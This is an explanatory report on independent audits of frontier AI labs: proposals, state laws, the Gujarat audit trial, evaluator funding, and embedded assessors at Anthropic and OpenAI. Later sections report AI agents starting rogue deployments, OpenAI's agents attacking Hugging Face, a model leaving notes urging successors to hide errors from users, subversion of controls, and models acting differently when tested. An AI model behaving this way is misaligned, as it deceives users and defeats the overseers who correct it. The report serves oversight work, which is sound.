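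The higher levels are out of reach because the auditor would have to know that nothing important was missing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, a tiny action that could undo all of a lab's other precautions. One partial remedy is compute accounting, which means looking for undisclosed training runs by tracking how a lab uses its computing power. This is technically difficult and would do little to stop such a theft, because copying a file takes almost no computing power. Auditors stationed inside the company and rewards for whistleblowers seem more useful against theft.

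Auditors would also need to see highly sensitive information without being able to leak it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they are still too inefficient for large models. Auditors would need continuous monitoring too, because a lab can switch off a safeguard in a moment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

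### Giving auditors access to secrets

Because an auditor who can see everything is a security risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the lab's premises or on laptops that the lab monitors, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. The lab could also split its secrets among several auditors so that no one auditor knew them all. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", small groups who see confidential information but stay out of decisions where that information would give them a conflict of interest. Labs could also run background checks on the auditors.

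The auditor's tests need protection as well as the lab's secrets, because a lab that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. A secure test environment would hide each side's information from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software designed to do this, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

Some labs will say that a document is too sensitive to show anyone. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, the labs with the most to hide would benefit most from secrecy.

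Auditors can check some claims without the company exposing this much. For example, an auditor checking the two-approval rule doesn't need to take a copy of the weights.

### When a finding expires

Financial auditors report on a year that has already ended, but AI labs may change their products several times a week, so a finding about them can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, such as the model's version and safety settings, and withdraw or downgrade the finding if a condition no longer held. A finding about the imaginary lab's weights might lapse if the lab moved them to a new data centre or changed who could approve a transfer.

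Different parts of the company would need different audit schedules. Auditors might review governance and security once or twice a year, and again after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the product's behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small update suspended a certificate, customers would soon ignore suspensions. But if the threshold were too high, a certificate would remain valid even after the product it described had changed substantially.

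### Accreditation and the auditor of auditors

Customers who can't judge a lab's security would also struggle to judge its auditor, so Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme. Individuals would first show that they understood AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biological risks. Firms would qualify through their accredited staff and their quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, who would take responsibility for the whole audit.

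Lead auditors would hold no shares in the lab, and people would have to wait before moving between labs and audit firms. The proposal also calls for ways to pay auditors that don't leave them financially dependent on the companies they examine.

A limit on how much an auditor may earn from any one client is harder to set. In other fields the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees, but there are so few frontier labs that a specialist auditor could easily exceed it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, which would mean accepting less independence.

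The auditors would answer to an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit publicly listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that set standards, inspected audits, fined auditors for serious violations and withdrew accreditation from bad ones. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Governments would approve the standards, and much of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

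### Objections and replies

A common complaint about audits is that they turn into box-ticking, with companies improving only what the auditor measures. Brundage and colleagues share this concern, so they want the goals of an audit to stay fixed while the methods change, with auditors free to choose their own tests and follow up on anything suspicious. They also recommend trying to break the safeguards, because a checklist won't reveal weaknesses its writers didn't anticipate.

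Auditors who choose their own methods can also choose easy ones, and labs might then look for the most lenient auditor. The paper's remedies include standard contract terms and a requirement to write down the questions and the criteria for success before seeing any results. These would help, but much would still depend on the auditor of auditors, which would need legislation to have real power.

There may also be too few qualified people. An audit of a whole lab could require experts in machine learning, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional services firms team up with small specialist ones, and that academics, including graduate students, train as auditors. Many people who already have the skills own shares in AI labs or recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would let them take part in limited roles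 if they disclosed their interests. That seems a reasonable compromise, although on a very technical question a specialist with a conflict of interest may be the only person on the team who understands the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues respond to the worry about leaks by saying that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers. This is fairly convincing for documents but less so for model weights, because a lab can't undo their theft by suing the auditor. The higher assurance levels would give more outsiders deeper access for longer, so an audit of the weights' security might slightly weaken it.

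A lab could sue an auditor over a critical report, and most audit organisations have far less money than the companies they would examine, so they might avoid auditing the most dangerous systems. The proposed solution is a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. Brundage and colleagues want it kept narrow, since a broad one could leave nobody liable when an audited system caused harm.

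The paper argues that private firms should do the audits rather than governments, because most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and because using private firms avoids concentrating too much power over AI in one institution. Governments would set the minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

### What Illinois requires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require audits of AI labs when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The requirement applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)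 notes that California and New York have otherwise similar laws but don't require independent audits.

The company must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the Act's requirements for its frontier AI framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines the framework as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Skadden says these protocols include the company's practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer, so the audit would probably cover the imaginary lab's two-approval rule.

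Like the audits Brundage and colleagues wanted, this one covers company practices and not just a model, but its scope is narrower. A framework for catastrophic risks need not address a chatbot that makes some users emotionally dependent. The company also writes the framework itself, so a lab that promised little might pass while one that promised more but occasionally broke its own rules might fail. Brundage and colleagues had already warned that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards for auditors to apply.

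The law is closer to the proposal on access. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that the auditor must get all necessary materials, have appropriate experience, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. A summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, adds that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The summary also gives a 30-day deadline for publishing a redacted report and sending it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

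Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. For a company that only just reached the threshold, a level 2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2% of annual revenue, not counting its own employees' time. The fines are also modest. Carahsoft lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so damage to its reputation might hurt a large lab that skipped an audit more than the fine would.

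### What California requires

California enacted two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026, neither of which requires a lab to have an audit. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency designates expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", which developers can choose whether to hire (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the agency must develop application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

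Under SB 813, an auditor is independent if it doesn't depend on the assessed company for its operations or management and the company doesn't control its conclusions. The company may pay the auditor at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and procedures, with members including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives labs an official setting to compare ideas about audits.

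The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee doesn't count by itself. Auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

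The rule for people moving from the auditor to the lab is weaker. Earlier drafts would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. The final law only forbids them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the lab next year therefore still has the incentive to be lenient that a cooling-off period is meant to remove.

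AB 1405 contains something like an assurance level. The auditor's report must describe anything within scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. But the law requires the auditor to give this report only to the company, whereas Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to see at least a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

Joining the registry is also much easier than earning the accreditation in the proposal. Auditors submit contact details, any certifications, a description of their services and their standard operating procedure, and the state says that registration is not an endorsement. When the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft, its representative said that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors and that a registry without them would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust, according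 to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The final law tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but there may be few for frontier AI yet.

Under the two California laws, the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or end a designation, but neither law provides for routine inspections of finished audits. A draft federal bill described by DLA Piper would go further by having the national government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. The state timelines are poorly aligned for now, because the first Illinois audits could begin on the same day that California's criteria for expert auditors are due, and a year before California's registry has to open.

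## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Under the Illinois law, each AI lab hires and pays its own auditor. Most audits in other industries work this way too, which gives auditors a reason to go easy on their clients. Probably the best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state's pollution regulator ran a two-year trial. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when someone else chose and paid the auditors.

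### The old system

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the trial would normally hire a private audit firm. The firm's staff had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the regulator.

The rules included decent safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit results were unreliable.

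Audit prices also suggested that many auditors were skipping some of the measurements. Plants that still hired their own auditors during the trial paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or a little under $500. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who skipped measurements could charge less, and one with a reputation for leniency would get more work.

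### What the reform changed

All 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, entered the trial. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the reformed system and left the rest under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. For these backchecks, college staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and used the same methods at the same places in the plant.

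In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still under the old system. They hadn't warned the auditors, so they could compare how honest the auditors were under each system.

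### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, but backchecks showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors also reported 73% of their readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. Many auditors had apparently made up readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

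Under the old system, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Far fewer auditors reported suspiciously favorable readings after the reform, though some still did.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied. Having better auditors at those plants therefore can't explain the difference.

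About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The improvement was mostly in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions in pollution. Plants slightly over the limit probably had little reason to cut pollution, even when audits were accurate, because the regulator rarely punished them severely. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. For AI labs, this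 suggests that a more truthful audit may not change much unless a bad result has consequences for the lab.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions.

### Why the trial can't say which part worked

Every plant in the reformed system had a randomly assigned auditor, a fixed audit fee and backchecks. The researchers could not separate the effects of these changes because they had too few plants to test each one alone.

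The parts may also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would get most of the work even if they were paid from a central pool. A higher fee would do little without backchecks, because an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Backchecks would be less effective if plants could reward lenient auditors by rehiring them.

When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers introduced it for all those plants at once, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. Auditors also seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a backcheck at one of them, which hints that the checks mattered too.

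A government that paid for AI audits from a central fund but let labs choose their auditors couldn't count on matching the Gujarat result. Even the full set of reforms tested there might work less well over time. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Financial auditing kept the client's fee

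Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, despite some notorious failures. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model for the proposed "auditor of auditors". The board decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The law also limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that this proposal failed. The American reform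 added something like Gujarat's backchecks without changing who chooses or pays the auditor.

Some evidence suggests that inspection improved audits. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies according to whether their governments let the board's inspectors in. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett's *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the accounts more. This evidence is encouraging but less direct than the evidence from Gujarat, where someone repeated the auditors' measurements.

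An oversight board also needs political support. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joel Seligman and the Shadow SEC* (2026) lists two statements from 2025 in which a group of law professors argued against abolishing the American board. The board survived, and its investor advisers were still meeting in October 2026.

### What a second auditor could recheck at an AI lab

Pollution is unusually easy to recheck, because a second auditor can sample the same pipe and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some AI audit findings are almost as easy to recheck. A second auditor could run the same test on the same version of a model, or repeat a trick that got past its safeguards. For the imaginary lab's two-approval rule, the second auditor could pull the same fifty transfer records and count the approvals.

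The lab would need to keep the tested version available for the second auditor. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" from outside the company, which could show whether both auditors had tested the same version. The lab also mustn't learn the test questions between the two audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see an evaluator's test prompts, so a second auditor could presumably reuse them.

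Two honest evaluators may still get different results. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system or several AI agents working together. Anyone who wanted to copy Gujarat's accuracy bonus would first have to find out how much disagreement is normal, because otherwise the scheme might punish auditors for bad luck.

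Other findings have no equivalent of a second water sample:

- An auditor can interview the same engineers again, but by then they know the questions and may have compared their answers.
- Two auditors can read the same documents and disagree about whether managers take safety seriously, with no measurement to settle it.
- If one auditor finds no sign that anyone has stolen the model weights, a second fruitless search adds only a little confidence, especially if both rely on the same logs.

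Financial auditors have to make such judgements too. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) discusses whether Meta should include a data centre venture in its own accounts. The answer depends on who controls the venture under contracts that investors can't read. Another accountant with access to the contracts could review the auditor's reasoning, but might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

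Incident investigations are somewhere in the middle. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and another researcher investigated, spending a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Another team might well find mistakes by going through the same records, but only if OpenAI gave it access.

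Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all doing much the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised organisations that assess frontier AI, which have different skills. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo Research looks mainly for deception by models. A random draw could easily pick the wrong specialist. It might be more practical for an outside body to choose a suitable auditor and keep it in place for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need a lot of time to learn how a client works.

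### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the lab, all of which have weaknesses, and think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. They don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

| Who pays | Why it might help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to look for harms that their policies don't cover |
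| A pool run by a regulator | It is closest to the Gujarat reform | The regulator needs money and enough expertise to choose auditors and set a realistic fee |
| Business customers in high-stakes fields | They suffer if the product is unsafe | Each may wait for another to pay, and they may not care about unreleased models |
| A levy on all labs | No single lab controls an auditor's income | If an industry body runs it, the labs may control that income together |
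| A mixture | The auditor depends less on any one payer | Outsiders may find it harder to tell who has influence |

Insurance has a precedent in TÜV, the German system of safety inspection, which Koivula and Tlaie trace to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. After the explosion, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. But boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to estimate the risk, and no single explosion could bankrupt the whole industry. An AI catastrophe might be too rare to price and too large to cover. Some insurers have already asked to exclude AI risks from their policies.

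Some evidence also supports charging the people who rely on a report. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the companies and the other charging investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new organisation to accredit and fund AI evaluators. It objects that labs either evaluate themselves or choose their outside evaluators.

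### Who pays AI evaluators now

AI evaluators are currently funded by a mix of donations and payments from AI companies. METR, a non-profit, relies on donations. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use.

METR's funding has grown very quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for around $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The larger figure includes promises, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million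 funding round in August. Its investors, unlike donors, will presumably want a return.

Anthropic has arranged for employees of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic and scrutinize it, and will fund them directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced this, it admitted that pooled or government funding would be better.

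The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, asks labs not to use evaluators that they own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. It also rules out any payment that depends on the findings. These conditions are sensible, and the one about other business might have disqualified Arthur Andersen. But a lab that pays a flat fee directly can meet them and still be free to choose a more lenient evaluator next time, and that freedom was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

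Evaluators funded by donations don't need to charge labs, but they still depend on them for access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their criticism because they need a lab's cooperation to see its next model. In Gujarat, plants had to use the auditor that the researchers assigned. METR has no comparable right to enter a lab, so a larger budget wouldn't secure its access.

Donors may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and have close ties to the AI industry. A second article (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*) complains that the Forum's detailed standard lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. The standard's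 checklist also has a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company, but not about whether they recently did or hope to. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and the team could still correctly answer "No".

An auditor can also have a conflict of interest if a competitor of the lab has invested in it. In 2025 Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire might have a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

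Bak-Coleman shows that these ties exist, but not that they have changed any findings. In Gujarat, everyone suspected the auditors, but backchecks were needed to find out how often they were wrong. A donor could check AI evaluators the same way by paying a second team to repeat a random fifth of their tests, if the labs gave that team the same access.

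## Outside assessors inside AI labs in 2026

Before 2026, AI labs mostly brought in outside evaluators to test models shortly before release. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside tests of hacking, deception and planning for laboratory work. During 2026, some evaluators became embedded assessors, who work inside a lab for a period with access to internal material. The labs still decide whom to let in. Most arguments have been about what the assessors may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

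### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The first large attempt at outside assessment inside AI labs was a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

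Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR also received non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its models were improving. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to stop, and it expected the risk to get substantially worse within months.

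METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier deals that required METR to submit some reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

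METR is frank about the weaknesses of this process. A company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved a disclosure, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. The companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says its need for good relationships with the labs influenced these choices. Brundage and colleagues had warned about this kind of pressure on evaluators.

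The pilot examined whole companies, not just one model at each. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of this kind are much more promising, for risks from misaligned AI, than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. That seems right, because a lab's own staff may use a model for months before any customer does.

METR's staff also did smaller jobs inside the labs. One staff member spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitors its internal agents, according to METR. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to do something similar at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left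 the building.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose anything it redacted. The evaluators found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

### The September pledges

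On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company as the first step of his plan to slow down AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Altman was under some pressure at the time because details of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face were still causing alarm.

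Later in September both companies signed the White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls". This is a much smaller promise than Altman's. A lab could keep it by showing an assessor a few documents about each control, without giving anyone a desk in the building or letting them look for problems the lab hadn't thought of.

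### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, six days after Amodei's pledge. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce, a research lab that tests AI models. Besides the rules about ownership and payment, the signatories want four things:

- Labs should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the lab's employees.
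- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, describe the terms of their access, and speak to the lab's board without a filter. The lab would have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and the evaluators' funding should be secure even if a lab dislikes the results.
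- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The exception for intellectual property could let labs avoid much of the second condition, since they might claim that almost anything about how they train their models is a trade secret.

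TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo Research considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent evaluation. This would include all relevant data, logs and documents, so that the evaluation would still work if the developer tried to hide something unfavourable. Apollo also excludes anyone on its staff who has a financial interest in the developer from the evaluation.

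Apollo Research argues that outsiders should examine a model's training run as well as the finished model, because testing the finished model may not reveal whether it is deceptive. They would look at intermediate versions of the model, the tasks it was trained on, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. An evaluator needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

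Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. The labs also feared that embedded staff could take what they learned to rivals. These concerns are reasonable, since assessors often need the information a lab considers most valuable to judge the risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to a closed group within the organisation. Attackers also target evaluators. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

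### METR's team at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (how a model is built). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies, but that it generally tries to share these details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what this team is doing.

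METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can only require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only organisation with this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

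- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The third tier adds the employee-like access that METR has.

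Anthropic is also working with Accenture's Faculty and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. That looks very much like the "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's letter rules out, so Accenture seems a doubtful choice.

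Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. For one thing, a bank can't choose its regulator. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out another difference in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, while METR's six people have to keep up with a huge volume of documents and also design their own tests, so they will leave some things unreviewed. Krell prefers the arrangement to having none, but thinks people should treat it as a pilot. His point about numbers is a good one, because six people can't read everything even with employee-level access. METR will have to rely on samples, and its conclusions may provide no more than level 2 assurance on the scale Brundage and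 colleagues proposed.

### Apollo's four claims about OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It said assessors would get some of the internal resources its researchers have, depending on what each evaluation needed. The four agreements differ a lot, and Apollo has published the most detail about its own.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, though Apollo didn't announce a start date. They will study subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening the controls on future versions of itself. OpenAI has already found similar behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving notes during training that advised its successors to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

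Apollo will test four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-team exercises do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

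Each claim covers a weakness in the others. If Apollo finds nothing suspicious in OpenAI's records of internal use, this is reassuring only when the fourth claim is true, because a model that could hide its reasoning might leave equally clean records. Good test results can also mislead, since Apollo and OpenAI have previously found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Evidence from training helps because Apollo can look for cases in which a model earned a reward for deceiving someone.

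In the first stage, OpenAI will let Apollo test selected models, released and unreleased, and versions saved partway through training. Apollo will also see relevant code and training data, test results, records of rewards, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. This access covers only the claims, models and periods that the two organisations have agreed on.

OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise, because an embarrassing fact about an unreleased model will often also be a trade secret.

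OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to raise a concern without the company finding out would probably go elsewhere.

### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will write two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, and list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

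OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, if Apollo found that one training run had rewarded deception, OpenAI might have the examples removed, but Apollo could still report the finding and explain that readers can't check it.

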